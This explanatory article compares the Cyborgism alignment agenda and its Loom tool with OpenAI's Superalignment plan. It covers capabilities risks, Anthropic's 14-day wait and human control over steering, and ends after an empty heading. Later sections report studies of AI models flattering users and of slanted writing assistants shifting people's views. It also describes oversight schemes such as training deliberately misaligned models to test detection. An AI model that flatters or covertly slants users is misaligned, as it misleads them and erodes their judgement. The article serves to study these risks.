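# The Debate over Cyborgism in AI Alignment: Capabilities Risks, Epistemic Risks and the Comparison with Automated Alignment Research

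## What Cyborgism and OpenAI's Superalignment plan proposed

Cyborgism is a proposal for speeding up research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A researcher thinks together with a language model, steering it closely and supplying all the goals. Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous janus proposed the idea in *Cyborgism*, published in February 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected websites that carry much of the informal debate about AI risk. They credit the name to Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture.

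OpenAI instead wanted to build AI systems that do the alignment research themselves while people oversee and evaluate the work. It described this plan in August 2022 and turned it into a large programme, Superalignment, in July 2023. Kees and janus wrote their post between those two dates, so they were responding to the 2022 plan.

Both camps worried that alignment research at human speed might be too slow, and both looked to AI for help. Models are usually aligned using people's judgments of their answers. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people will not be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves reliably. They thought such systems could arrive within the decade, and they had no method for controlling them. Kees and janus expected humanity to eventually lose control of its future to autonomous AI unless people manage to coordinate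 against it. The two camps disagreed about what kind of AI to use and how much of the thinking to give it.

A base model, such as the original GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same opening can lead to different continuations. Companies usually go on to tune the base model into an assistant. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. In this method, people rate answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely.

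janus calls base models simulators: they continue any text plausibly, whoever is supposed to be speaking in it, and have no goals of their own. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions to reach goals, with little human help. Most of the argument for Cyborgism hangs on keeping these two apart.

### OpenAI's plan of 2022

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposes training models with human feedback, training models to help people judge the output of other models, and training models to do alignment research.

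People had preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model tuned with human feedback, to those of a base model a hundred times larger, and the tuning used less than 2 percent of the computation that had gone into GPT-3's original training. But human feedback stops working when a task is too hard for people to judge, such as finding every flaw in a large body of code, so OpenAI also wanted models that assist the judges. It had trained one model to criticise its own summaries, and people who saw those criticisms found 50 percent more flaws on average.

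Kees and janus objected mainly to the next step. OpenAI expected its systems to take over more and more of the research while human researchers moved from producing it to reviewing it, until people could "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor". Leike and his coauthors thought that fairly narrow systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields would be enough, and that these would be easier to align than more general ones. They also acknowledged that the plan could fail because the least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless somebody has aligned it first.

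### The case against research assistants

Kees and janus ask how much useful thinking people can get out of AI before losing control of it. They mostly leave aside ways to delay that loss of control. They think a good scheme gets the most from existing models without shortening the time left, and that automated research assistants do badly on both counts.

"Cyborgism" argues that people who set out to automate research tend to keep the existing process and put a machine in a human's place at some step, much as the first car makers kept the carriage and replaced the horse. A base model is a poor substitute for a human researcher, so developers have to make it more goal-directed, more coherent, better informed about its situation and more reliable. A dangerous autonomous agent would need all of these traits too. The post also argues that the benefit would be brief, because by the time the assistant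 is good enough to change the pace of research, an agent that could take control is probably close.

Kees and janus also don't think that a more modest system, such as an "oracle" AI that only answers questions, avoids the problem. A base model is a bad oracle because a correct answer is only one of many ways a document that opens with a question might continue. A good oracle has to try to answer, break the question into parts, stay coherent and know present-day facts. They conclude that building a good oracle brings agents closer, even if the oracle itself is safe.

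They also object that tuning discards much of what a base model can do. They describe ChatGPT as playing one limited character, with a bias towards answering in the same sort of way each time. This complaint rests largely on their own experience with both kinds of model, but OpenAI had reported something similar in 2022, when it wrote that some customers found InstructGPT's responses significantly less creative than those of the untuned models, a difference its benchmarks had not revealed.

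So Kees and janus propose to leave the supposed flaws alone and use them. There are four.

The first is weak goal-direction. Text from a base model drifts, and a small change to the prompt can change its direction completely. A simulator will follow any line of thought the researcher starts, whereas an agent tends to resist being led away from its goal.

The model is also poor at staying coherent over long stretches. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an error in that text serves as evidence that more errors belong there, which makes further mistakes more likely. But a researcher can delete or replace the context and have the model start the problem afresh, which people find hard to do with their own minds.

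A base model is also poorly grounded in reality. It relies on general knowledge and its prompt, so without help it cannot tell what day it is. This weak grounding lets it reason readily from false or impossible premises, and in the voice of almost any character.

Robustness depends on how bad a model's worst outputs are, which matters a great deal for a product with millions of users. A researcher who can discard bad outputs cares more about the best one, so high variance helps. If one continuation in twenty is worth keeping, a batch of twenty independent tries contains at least one good one about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice, the researcher benefits only if they can recognise the good one.

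The "cyborg" is the person and the model working as one system. The person knows from long practice how the model is likely to behave, has tools for controlling it precisely and, according to the post, does all of the steering. Kees and janus wanted to build more such tools and train alignment researchers to use them. In the longer term, they imagined models personalised to each researcher, brain recordings as an extra input, and groups of people connecting their thinking by sharing their models, though they warned that this was extremely speculative. They said the weakest link in their thinking about risk was the chance that AI researchers outside alignment would adopt the tools.

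### A session with Loom

Their standard example of a cyborg's tool is Loom, which janus built. It grew out of janus's use of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that in 2020 was the only public way to reach GPT-3. janus noticed that the model's first reply was typically much worse than what it could produce with luck or enough retries, each of which took fifteen seconds, and that several replies to the same text were often worth continuing. The game could not store branches, so janus kept them in linked documents, then in a canvas app, and then wrote a web app that ran many copies of the game in parallel. After getting direct access to GPT-3, janus built Loom. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes a writing tool of the same design.

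Suppose a researcher wants new objections to a scheme for training safe AI. Asking a base model directly is unlikely to work well, for the reason given above, so she writes the beginning of a document in which objections would naturally appear, such as a forum thread with a summary of the scheme at the top and the opening words of a critical comment underneath. She then sets the number and length of the continuations, as *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* explains.

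Suppose a user asks Loom for six continuations of her text. Loom sends the text to the model six times and adds the results as branches of a tree. Two are nonsense, three repeat objections she already knows, and one starts on a point that is new to her. She picks that one and prunes the nonsense. The last sentence of the chosen branch goes off track, so she replaces it with the first half of a better one and asks for six continuations from there. She usually reaches the next fork within a paragraph. If the branch stops being useful, she returns to an earlier fork and grows another. The tool's public code repository, *loom*, by the programmer socketteer, lists commands for all of these steps, and for merging passages, moving them to a new parent and saving an edit as a separate branch.

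janus calls the procedure manual iterative rejection sampling. The number of continuations at a fork runs from fewer than five to more than a hundred, depending on how hard it is to get something satisfactory. janus writes little, sometimes a single word, and steers mostly by choosing. A choice carries surprisingly little information: picking one branch out of eight adds at most three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), while the branch itself may be a hundred words long. janus remarked on this too, writing that far more seemed to come out of the system than had gone in.

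Where the program branches also matters. At many points in a text, only one next token is plausible, and the model gives it a probability above 99 percent. Forcing a branch there produces gibberish, so Reynolds and McDonell tried an adaptive rule under which the program branches where the model spreads its probability over several tokens.

Reynolds and McDonell tested their tool on five people, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of fiction with GPT-3. Three of the five reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before. This is weak evidence for Cyborgism, since there were few users and they were writing stories. The tests also revealed a problem that is more relevant to research. When the interface made it easy to generate text but hard to change it, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's output. Reynolds and McDonell responded by making editing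 easier and adding free-floating notes and ways to join branches by hand.

### What janus got out of it

In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus describes working this way. janus used GPT-3 intensively for about six months and then mostly stopped, and later came to regard stopping as a mistake. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300. janus used the model to explore new framings of alignment, draft forum posts from outlines, argue with simulated alignment researchers and generate imaginary comment sections for drafts. When a collaborator suggested an idea, janus would reply, more or less truthfully, that GPT had suggested it weeks before.

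janus concedes that GPT-3 "has not been massively directly helpful to me for doing alignment research". The model was too weak, and direct contributions to alignment are hard to make in any case.

The gains janus claims are indirect. janus learned how such models behave by spending long hours with GPT-3. In 2020, janus was writing about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model sets out its reasoning before it answers, about two years before the technique became widely known. The theory of simulators came from the same sessions. janus also expected the skill of steering a weak model to carry over to stronger ones, and the next generation of models to be much more directly useful.

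This is decent evidence that people learn about base models by studying them closely, which has some value for alignment if future systems resemble them. There is little evidence here that cyborgism speeds up alignment research. Kees and janus acknowledge this, describing much of their evidence as anecdotal and listing ineffectiveness as the most obvious way for the agenda to fail.

### Superalignment

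Five months later, on 5 July 2023, OpenAI committed to the opposite course and announced a new team led by Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Leike, the head of alignment. It pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, and gave it the same four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI said a solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community.

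OpenAI's immediate goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It would then use vast computing power to scale up the work and align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI would have to align the first automated researcher by other means, and most of the announcement is about how it planned to do that.

OpenAI's Superalignment plan begins with training. Other AI systems would help judge tasks that people cannot easily judge themselves, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model trained on tasks that people can check behaves on tasks that they cannot. It would then validate the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Finally, the team would test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its methods caught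 the worst of them.

Unlike the 2022 plan, the Superalignment plan has money and a deadline, and its idea of testing is much clearer. The test with deliberately misaligned models addresses the earlier worry that even the first useful model might be dangerous, though planted faults are presumably easier to catch than those that arise on their own. It doesn't answer the objection in *Cyborgism* that a human-level automated researcher is itself the kind of system that brings the danger closer. Cyborgism and Superalignment also use human judgement at very different stages. In Loom, a person judges every paragraph or so as the thought develops, while under Superalignment people would mostly judge finished research with help from other AI systems.

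### What became of the two projects

Cyborgism had its busiest year in 2023. Kees led a team of eleven at AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which volunteers try out research together. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2023) reports that the team took on six projects and used Loom with a base model throughout. One project imitated the comments a draft might receive on the Alignment Forum, and another added a questioner to a note-taking program. GPT-4 wrote most of the team's summary. In May, *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, Jozdien and Kees, 2023) gave newcomers a gentler introduction to the agenda. That summer, janus and Kees became mentors at MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) records that the programme also included a workshop on exploring base models with Loom.

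The next tool moved some way from the original idea by having the AI prompt the human. *Pantheon Interface* (Kees and Sofia Vanhanen, 2024) presented an app, released in July 2024, in which the user types out a train of thought and AI characters break in with questions and comments. Kees and Vanhanen had meant base models to play these characters, but the models produced nonsense as soon as they were given a user's own writing, which looked nothing like their prompts. Chat models played the characters instead, and a base model was used only to guess the user's next thought. This result is awkward for the agenda, because sensitivity to small changes in the text was one of the strengths it prized in 2023, and that sensitivity helped only people willing to adapt their writing to the model. Kees and Vanhanen point out that Loom requires its users to adapt in this way, which Pantheon was meant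 to avoid.

Nicholas Kees Dupuis has since turned to conversation among people. On the Alignment Forum, he describes himself as a cofounder, with Vanhanen, of Mosaic Labs, which is developing a platform called Nexus to improve how groups reason together. The yearly surveys of alignment research for 2023, 2024 and 2025 all link to the original post, so the idea is still known, but the links are weak evidence that anyone is still working on it. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* topic page is a stub.

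Superalignment also ended early. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months into its four-year plan, and the company dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. OpenAI still wanted to automate research, and in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Those goals cover AI research in general, including the work on more powerful systems that Kees and janus had hoped alignment could outpace.

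## Whether cyborg tools would speed up dangerous AI

Kees and janus worried that their own tools might also speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful and so brings dangerous agents closer. When safety researchers unintentionally speed up this work, people in the field call it a capabilities externality. *Cyborgism* describes two ways the agenda could produce one. The people building cyborg tools could turn them into agents while trying to make them more useful, or capabilities researchers could use the finished tools to think better.

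### How a useful tool becomes an agent

The agenda needs AI that is very useful but has very little agency. Wikipedia fits that description, and making it more accurate would make it more useful without adding any agency. ChatGPT is a little more agentic because it distils information on request, which in some ways makes it more useful than Wikipedia. Kees and janus admit that it is hard to imagine a system that is much more useful but no more agentic, because nearly every improvement they can think of adds some agency.

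They give the example of someone designing a missile who wants it to hit its target more often. She can reshape it to reduce turbulence, or build an aiming system that allows finer adjustments. But she cannot perfectly predict the wind or the missile's vibrations, which limits how accurate it can be. To get past this limit, she installs a computer that corrects the course in flight. This makes the missile much better, but it also hands a small part of the pursuit of the goal to the machine. If she keeps making improvements of this kind, she ends up with an agent.

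The same could happen to Loom. A researcher tired of pruning nonsense might add a filter that does it for her. Next she might have a program rank the remaining branches by how well they address her question, and later let it pick the best branch and continue for ten paragraphs before asking her again. By then the software does most of the steering. She has used no reinforcement learning, but Kees and janus warn that if a system does the things an agent would typically do, its builder has probably just made an agent in some novel way.

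Steering a model also produces data that could be used to automate the steering. Kees and janus expected that people would always be tempted to collect this data and use it that way. Loom's records would suit this purpose well because each fork shows which continuation the user preferred to the others. A user who picks one branch out of eight in effect supplies seven comparisons, much like those that reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from.

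Kees and janus propose using data from cyborgs at work to tune models to their users, and janus would like to train on interaction data and human feedback. They concede in a footnote that such tuning could slide into ordinary capabilities research. Their main safeguards are constant vigilance and a preference for projects where the trade-off between usefulness and agency is easy to see. They also suggest tasks that need little sustained direction, such as noticing that a problem resembles one in another field. These measures don't remove the temptation to advance capabilities, which comes from wanting the tools to work better.

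### Tools that capabilities researchers could use

Kees and janus worried most about other people adopting the tools. One commenter on the post shared this concern and saw a real danger in dual use, because the same tool can serve both alignment and capabilities research. The commenter saw no special danger in people augmenting themselves with passive AI.

Capabilities researchers run experiments, get results quickly and advance largely by trial and error. Alignment research is more verbal and philosophical, and often involves little empirical testing, though Kees and janus make an exception for areas such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. A tool for thinking and writing should therefore help alignment research more than capabilities research.

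Kees and janus don't put much weight on this argument, however. Alignment research may be so verbal only because the field is immature, in which case good alignment research will eventually resemble capabilities research and benefit from the same tools. And capabilities researchers have made a lot of progress without understanding much about how intelligence works, so they might gain a great deal from thinking better. Kees and janus conclude that anything they develop probably has uses in both alignment and capabilities research.

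So they considered mild barriers, which were to avoid public demonstrations and tools that anyone could use straight out of the box. If those looked too weak, they would keep much of the work closed-source and restrict access. They also said they had to be willing to abandon a line of work or shut down the whole project.

They expected the mild barriers to weaken as the tools improved. Few outsiders will struggle with an awkward program for a small gain, but if it doubled a researcher's output, people would put up with the awkwardness, ask for access or build their own from a description. One cautious group can't prevent this. Kees and janus mention the unilateralist's curse: when many people can each act alone, the most optimistic person may go ahead even if nearly everyone else thinks the action is harmful.

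In practice, access to Loom was only loosely restricted. When a reader of the post asked for a video demonstration, another commenter shared a playlist. The commenter said that the public version of Loom was old and difficult to use and that the newer ones were proprietary or not publicly accessible, but invited the reader to get in touch about using them. By the reasoning above, this probably did little harm at the time, because the tools were still weak.

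Leaks looked worse because far more people worked in machine learning than in alignment. A rough 2023 estimate, now outdated, put at least 100,000 people in machine learning research and about 300 in technical alignment research. If 1 percent of the larger group had adopted a cyborg tool, they would have outnumbered the entire alignment field three to one. But headcount exaggerates the damage. Suppose the tool doubles each user's output and everyone's output simply adds up. Capabilities research as a whole then goes 1 percent faster, while alignment research doubles its speed if all 300 people adopt the tool. Barriers that let some leaks through can therefore still be worth having.

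### When a tool that helps both sides is worth having

Kees and janus aimed for differential acceleration, which means speeding up alignment research more than capabilities research. Suppose alignment needs another A years of work and dangerous AI is C years away. If a new tool divides A by a and C by c, the time to spare changes from C − A to C/c − A/a. The tool helps if the time to spare grows.

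If nobody has the tool and A and C are both 10, alignment and dangerous AI arrive at the same time. The table shows what three different tools would do.

| Speed-up of alignment (a) | Speed-up of capabilities (c) | Years until alignment is solved | Years until dangerous AI | Years to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 5 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 8.3 | 5 | −3.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A tool that speeds up both alignment and capabilities research tenfold could still do harm, even though the time to spare stays at zero. Governments would have one year instead of ten to pass laws and negotiate with each other, and the tool does little to speed up that work.

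In this model, a tool can also shorten alignment's delay without removing it. Suppose alignment needs 20 years and dangerous AI is 10 years away. Speeding up both tenfold cuts the gap from ten years to one, but alignment still comes too late. For alignment to finish first, a/c has to be larger than A/C, so in this example the tool must speed up alignment more than twice as much as capabilities. Kees and janus expected humanity to lose control by default, which suggests they thought alignment was behind. If alignment is behind, a tool that speeds it up only somewhat more than capabilities may not change the outcome.

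Progress in capabilities also depends on computing power, which better thinking does not directly supply, so c may stay low even if many capabilities researchers adopt the tool. But alignment researchers may need to study stronger models before they can make progress, in which case their work can't speed up independently of capabilities research.

### Should cyborg software be open?

In *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, a LessWrong user who had built a cyborg tool argued for publishing it. The developer thought that poor interfaces hide much of what people and models can already do together (a capabilities overhang), and that public debate therefore lags behind the real state of AI. The post expresses this lag as the model's capability multiplied by the difference between how much the best possible interface and the current one amplify it. The developer argued that publishing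 better tools would shrink the overhang and help funders and policymakers see the danger sooner. The developer also thought that capabilities researchers, who mostly write code, already had good tools for that, while alignment researchers spend more time reading, writing and persuading people.

The developer then asked the AI model Claude for criticism and got the objection that people who see what AI can do might respond by building more of it, and that many researchers who fully accept the danger work on capabilities anyway. The post does not answer this objection.

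A commenter made the same point, leaning towards the view that the people inspired to build powerful AI would do more damage than the people frightened by it could prevent, because a single successful builder could be enough to kill everyone. On this view, alignment researchers should have easier access than the general public to both cyborg tools and insights about AI. The developer replied that the overhang could not last. Sooner or later "the dam will burst", perhaps because a weakly superintelligent AI builds the tools itself, and humanity would then face power it had not prepared for. The commenter agreed that the dam would burst and took this as a reason to delay it, to give people more time to find a solution.

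So they disagreed mainly about whether a warning would change people's behaviour quickly enough. The response to a warning can be mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the drastic speed of recent progress as one of two reasons why companies must slow down. But he also argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and Anthropic has kept building it.

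The developer became less sure about publishing, partly because of chain-of-thought prompting, the technique janus had written about in 2020. The developer noted that OpenAI later trained its model o1 to reason this way, so a technique people had found by experimenting was built into a model's weights about four years later. This is a good example of open-ended exploration finding something valuable for capabilities, and restricting access to Loom would not have contained it, since anyone can describe the technique in a sentence. But it doesn't show that janus brought dangerous AI any closer, because by janus's own account other heavy users of GPT-3 knew about the technique early on, so it would very likely have spread anyway.

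Companies also have a commercial reason to release cyborg tools widely. One commenter on LessWrong recommended Cyborgism partly because tools that speed up alignment work are useful for many other things, so a for-profit company could develop them quickly. That's plausible, but having so many uses also makes the tools hard to contain. A company can't sell much to a few hundred alignment researchers, and its other customers will ask for reliability and automation, the improvements that Kees and janus feared would lead to agents.

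### The laboratories built agents anyway

Another reply to this worry is that cyborg tools hardly matter, because AI companies will build agents whatever the alignment community does. One commenter on the original post expected agents to outcompete cyborgs, since people would slow the cyborgs down. Another pointed out that this slowness also limits the damage, because a system that waits for a person's choices cannot rapidly improve itself.

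The prediction about agents has held up well, as they now carry out long software tasks with little help. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). In the model above, this means c is already close to 2 at Anthropic.

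A few researchers' restraint did not stop AI companies from building agents, which weakens the hope of buying time by avoiding them. The companies' agents also make Loom and similar tools somewhat less worrying, because whatever these tools add to capabilities research comes on top of what the agents already do, and the extra effect is probably small. Nobody has measured that effect, though, and it could grow. As agents take over the coding, people at AI companies spend more of their effort deciding what to try, which is the kind of thinking that cyborg tools are meant to improve. The argument that these tools would do little for capabilities research because it is mostly coding is therefore weaker than it was in 2023.

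### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has started an experiment that allows agents but restricts what researchers do with them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a waiting period meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities.

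The commitment rules out only that use. As worded, it leaves Anthropic free to test the new model, use it for alignment research and continue capabilities research with older models. An earlier proposal, annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), was stricter. Under it, a developer would file a short fingerprint of the model's weights with an outside auditor, then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed.

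If Anthropic gives its alignment researchers the new model during the wait, they will briefly have a better tool than their colleagues in capabilities research, a modest form of differential acceleration. With a new frontier model every three months, for example, they would have this advantage about 15 percent of the time. Anthropic can also enforce such a rule more easily than a cyborgist could, because it controls access to its unreleased models, while a cyborgist cannot control how others use published software.

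The wait would probably not delay dangerous AI by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of a 14-day wait maintained throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. The median delay was about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated a 37-day delay for superintelligence, but they used the same group's model, so the two estimates are not independent. They explain that the effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They add that Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two.

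Amodei proposes an initial legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a company on track to destroy the world should delay that outcome whether or not its competitors do. He calculates that the rule would delay it by only 84 days, even if Anthropic releases six more generations of models before losing control and all progress stops during each wait.

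The rule also depends on Anthropic being able to tell which research is "aimed at" improving capabilities. OpenAI's tuning of InstructGPT was alignment research, and it also produced a model that people preferred to use.

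## Whether the researcher stays in charge of the thinking

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus define a cyborg by who directs its thinking. They write that the person is in control because "the human is the only one steering", not merely because the person is the most powerful part of the system. If they are wrong, Cyborgism loses its main advantage over research agents, because something other than the researcher's goals would again shape the research where nobody can inspect it.

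### Why a base model is not supposed to steer

Kees and janus picture thinking as a journey of many small mental movements. An agent's preferences nudge the journey at critical points, and many small nudges in the same direction take the agent where it wants to go. Kees and janus argue that a base model has no such preferences, because its training rewards only accurate prediction, and steering towards a distant outcome would sometimes require it to predict the next token less accurately. They compare prompting to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball isn't trying to get anywhere, though its path gets harder to predict the further it rolls.

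They also admit a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency. They had no formal account of agency to check a system against and relied on researchers' good judgement.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thought the most fundamental problem with becoming a cyborg was that we can't say whether a person keeps control of the cyborg they join. Someone who joins with a model without understanding what they are doing might be in control, be under the control of the machine part, or end up somewhere in between. Krueger thought only the first outcome was likely to be aligned enough.

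A commenter defending the agenda asked whether cyborgs were any worse in this respect than other systems with a human in the loop, and said the whole point was to find systems in which the person stays fully in control. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Krueger's question, as the commenter more or less acknowledged by calling an answer critical to success.

Another commenter expected the failure to look like "an emergent goal structure that wasn't really present in either part", rather than a struggle between person and machine. For example, a researcher might keep the branches that excite her. That text becomes the model's context, so the model produces more like it. After a few hours, her work with the model could have turned into a grand theory, although she sat down to examine one modest assumption and the model had no goal of its own. The commenter still thought cyborgs would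 in many ways be easier to align than AI, since the problem grows gradually and people have long lived with technologies that change how they think.

A later commenter who liked the agenda said the claim about steering was false without qualification, because steering also happens within each step the model takes. The commenter also asked how to interpret simulated characters that seem to pursue goals. A base model may have no goals of its own and still write a character who wants to persuade the reader.

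If the ground under the rolling ball slopes slightly north everywhere, the ball ends up in the north, however often someone picks it up and turns it. A steady bias in the model can therefore have much of the effect that Kees and janus attribute only to preferences.

janus's own account of where Loom came from shows how hard it is to divide the credit. In one of janus's early stories, a character broke off a fight to explain that a "Loom of Time" was weaving reality. janus had another character ask about it, and one branch produced an operating manual, complete with an interface and principles for the operator. janus believed that this could only have happened because many earlier choices had brought the story into line with a half-formed idea. But janus had not chosen or expected a manual. janus already wanted a tool that could store branches, so the goal was janus's, while a good deal of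 the content came from the model.

### How much a person can steer by choosing

A rough calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements, shows how both can be true. Suppose Loom offers eight equally likely continuations at each fork, so that each choice conveys 3 bits, as much as answering three yes-or-no questions. Suppose also that each continuation is 100 tokens long and that specifying which tokens the model drew takes an assumed 2 bits per token, or about 200 bits per continuation. After fifty forks, the researcher has supplied 150 of the text's roughly 10,000 bits, or about 1.5 percent.

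Those 150 bits still give her a lot of control, because they are enough to pick one path among 2¹⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁵. Each choice also becomes part of the context for everything after it, so an early choice can determine the subject of the whole text. She can raise her share by editing, or by choosing from 100 continuations at a time, as janus sometimes does. Each choice among 100 conveys about 6.6 bits.

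Choosing among continuations gives the researcher strong control over where the text goes but much less over what it leaves out, because she can choose only from what appears. If a fatal objection to her scheme turns up in one continuation in a thousand, and she sees 400 continuations over fifty forks, she has about a 33 percent chance of seeing the objection even once (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). If it never appears, she gets no sign that she has missed it.

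### False and biased content

Kees and janus wrote that alignment researchers need not care about much of what OpenAI was fixing in its models, such as offensive output that would embarrass a company. A commenter replied that some of these faults are errors in how the model represents the world. If a model writes that men are doctors and women are nurses without being asked to play a character who thinks so, the problem is inaccuracy as well as offensiveness, and a researcher has reason to worry about using the model.

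*The Compleat Cybornaut* warns newcomers that a model does not make up for a user's ignorance. The user has to write a skilful prompt, spot inventions and contradictions in the result, and ask good follow-up questions, all of which get harder the less she knows. The guide treats this as more a benefit than a flaw, because planning should stay with the human. It adds that drift does much less harm in fiction than in science, since a strange turn in a story can pass for a plot twist, while a single false claim in a scientific paper can lead the model to produce more bad science. The warning about ignorance applies even to experts in alignment research, who are partly ignorant about the field's open questions.

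A slant in a model's suggestions is harder to catch than a false statement. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on a version of GPT-3, that suggested continuations whenever they paused. Hidden instructions slanted its suggestions towards one side. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

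Their opinions also shifted, though less than their writing did. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of the people whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. Haste explains only part of the effect on the writing, because people who spent four to six minutes on the task also leaned towards the assistant's position. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those who agreed with it found the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed.

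In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI assistant's suggestions influence writers. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they thought, so the writers turned to judging whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant and then began accepting sentences without reading to the end. Another said they had not been influenced, because they had turned some suggestions down. But even rejected suggestions influenced what people wrote, because they rebutted points they might not otherwise have raised.

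Two newer preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants, support the same conclusion. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found that people's attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete tool. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The science journalist Requarth (2026) writes in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* that warning people beforehand made no difference.

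Warnings may work better against open persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT discussed economic policy with 2,144 Americans and tried to persuade them of the consensus among orthodox economists. Some of them first read that its training data favoured the opposing political party, which made ChatGPT less persuasive. But ChatGPT had been told to stay truthful and was arguing for the mainstream expert view, so the warning may have led some people to keep mistaken beliefs. A researcher who distrusts everything a model writes would have the same problem.

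These experiments tested members of the public on short texts, and an alignment researcher who has thought about a problem for years is presumably harder to persuade. The assistants also differed from a base model in Loom. Jakesch and colleagues used a tuned model, which followed the writer's opinion when the writer argued strongly against the view it had been told to promote. To prevent this, they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. A base model in Loom gets no such instructions, so it is more likely to amplify the researcher's existing view than to replace it.

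Loom, however, makes judging text the main activity. If judging suggestions before forming a view makes people easy to influence, Loom could expose its users to a lot of influence. Its users do have one advantage over the people in these studies, because they decide when to ask for text and can write down their own answers first. Loom also keeps the branches a researcher doesn't follow unless she deletes them, so a colleague could later check which ideas she passed over.

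### Ideas that merely sound right

A researcher's thinking can drift even if they avoid every false statement. In a related LessWrong discussion, one commenter defended using models for brainstorming because people tend to keep thinking in the direction they started. The commenter argued that random but relevant text can help people change direction more sharply while they still do the real work. But the same commenter worried that the habit might weaken a person's ability to reason about how things actually work, and pull their ideas towards whatever sounds plausible. How bad this gets would depend on how seriously the person takes the model's output.

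Generating more text does not solve this. Suppose that out of 100 continuations, two contain a sound new argument and ten contain one that only seems sound. A researcher who can't tell them apart and picks one of the twelve at random has a 17 percent chance of picking a sound one. With 1,000 continuations she has 20 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones, so her chance is the same. If she learns to reject nine out of ten unsound arguments, it rises to 67 percent. So for this kind of work her judgement matters far more than the number of branches, and drift is dangerous because it may weaken that judgement.

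Tuned models also flatter users (sycophancy), which makes drift more pleasant. Requarth reports that a study published in *Science* in March 2026 tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' positions nearly 50 percent more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and often described the models behind them as objective or fair. These findings apply fairly directly to Pantheon, the 2024 successor to Loom, because it used chat models for its characters.

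One advantage of Cyborgism is that base models have not been tuned to please raters. But a base model continues the document it is given. If the document sounds enthusiastic, the next paragraph probably will too, and a user who discards the critical continuations ends up flattering herself.

### Whether an expert would notice

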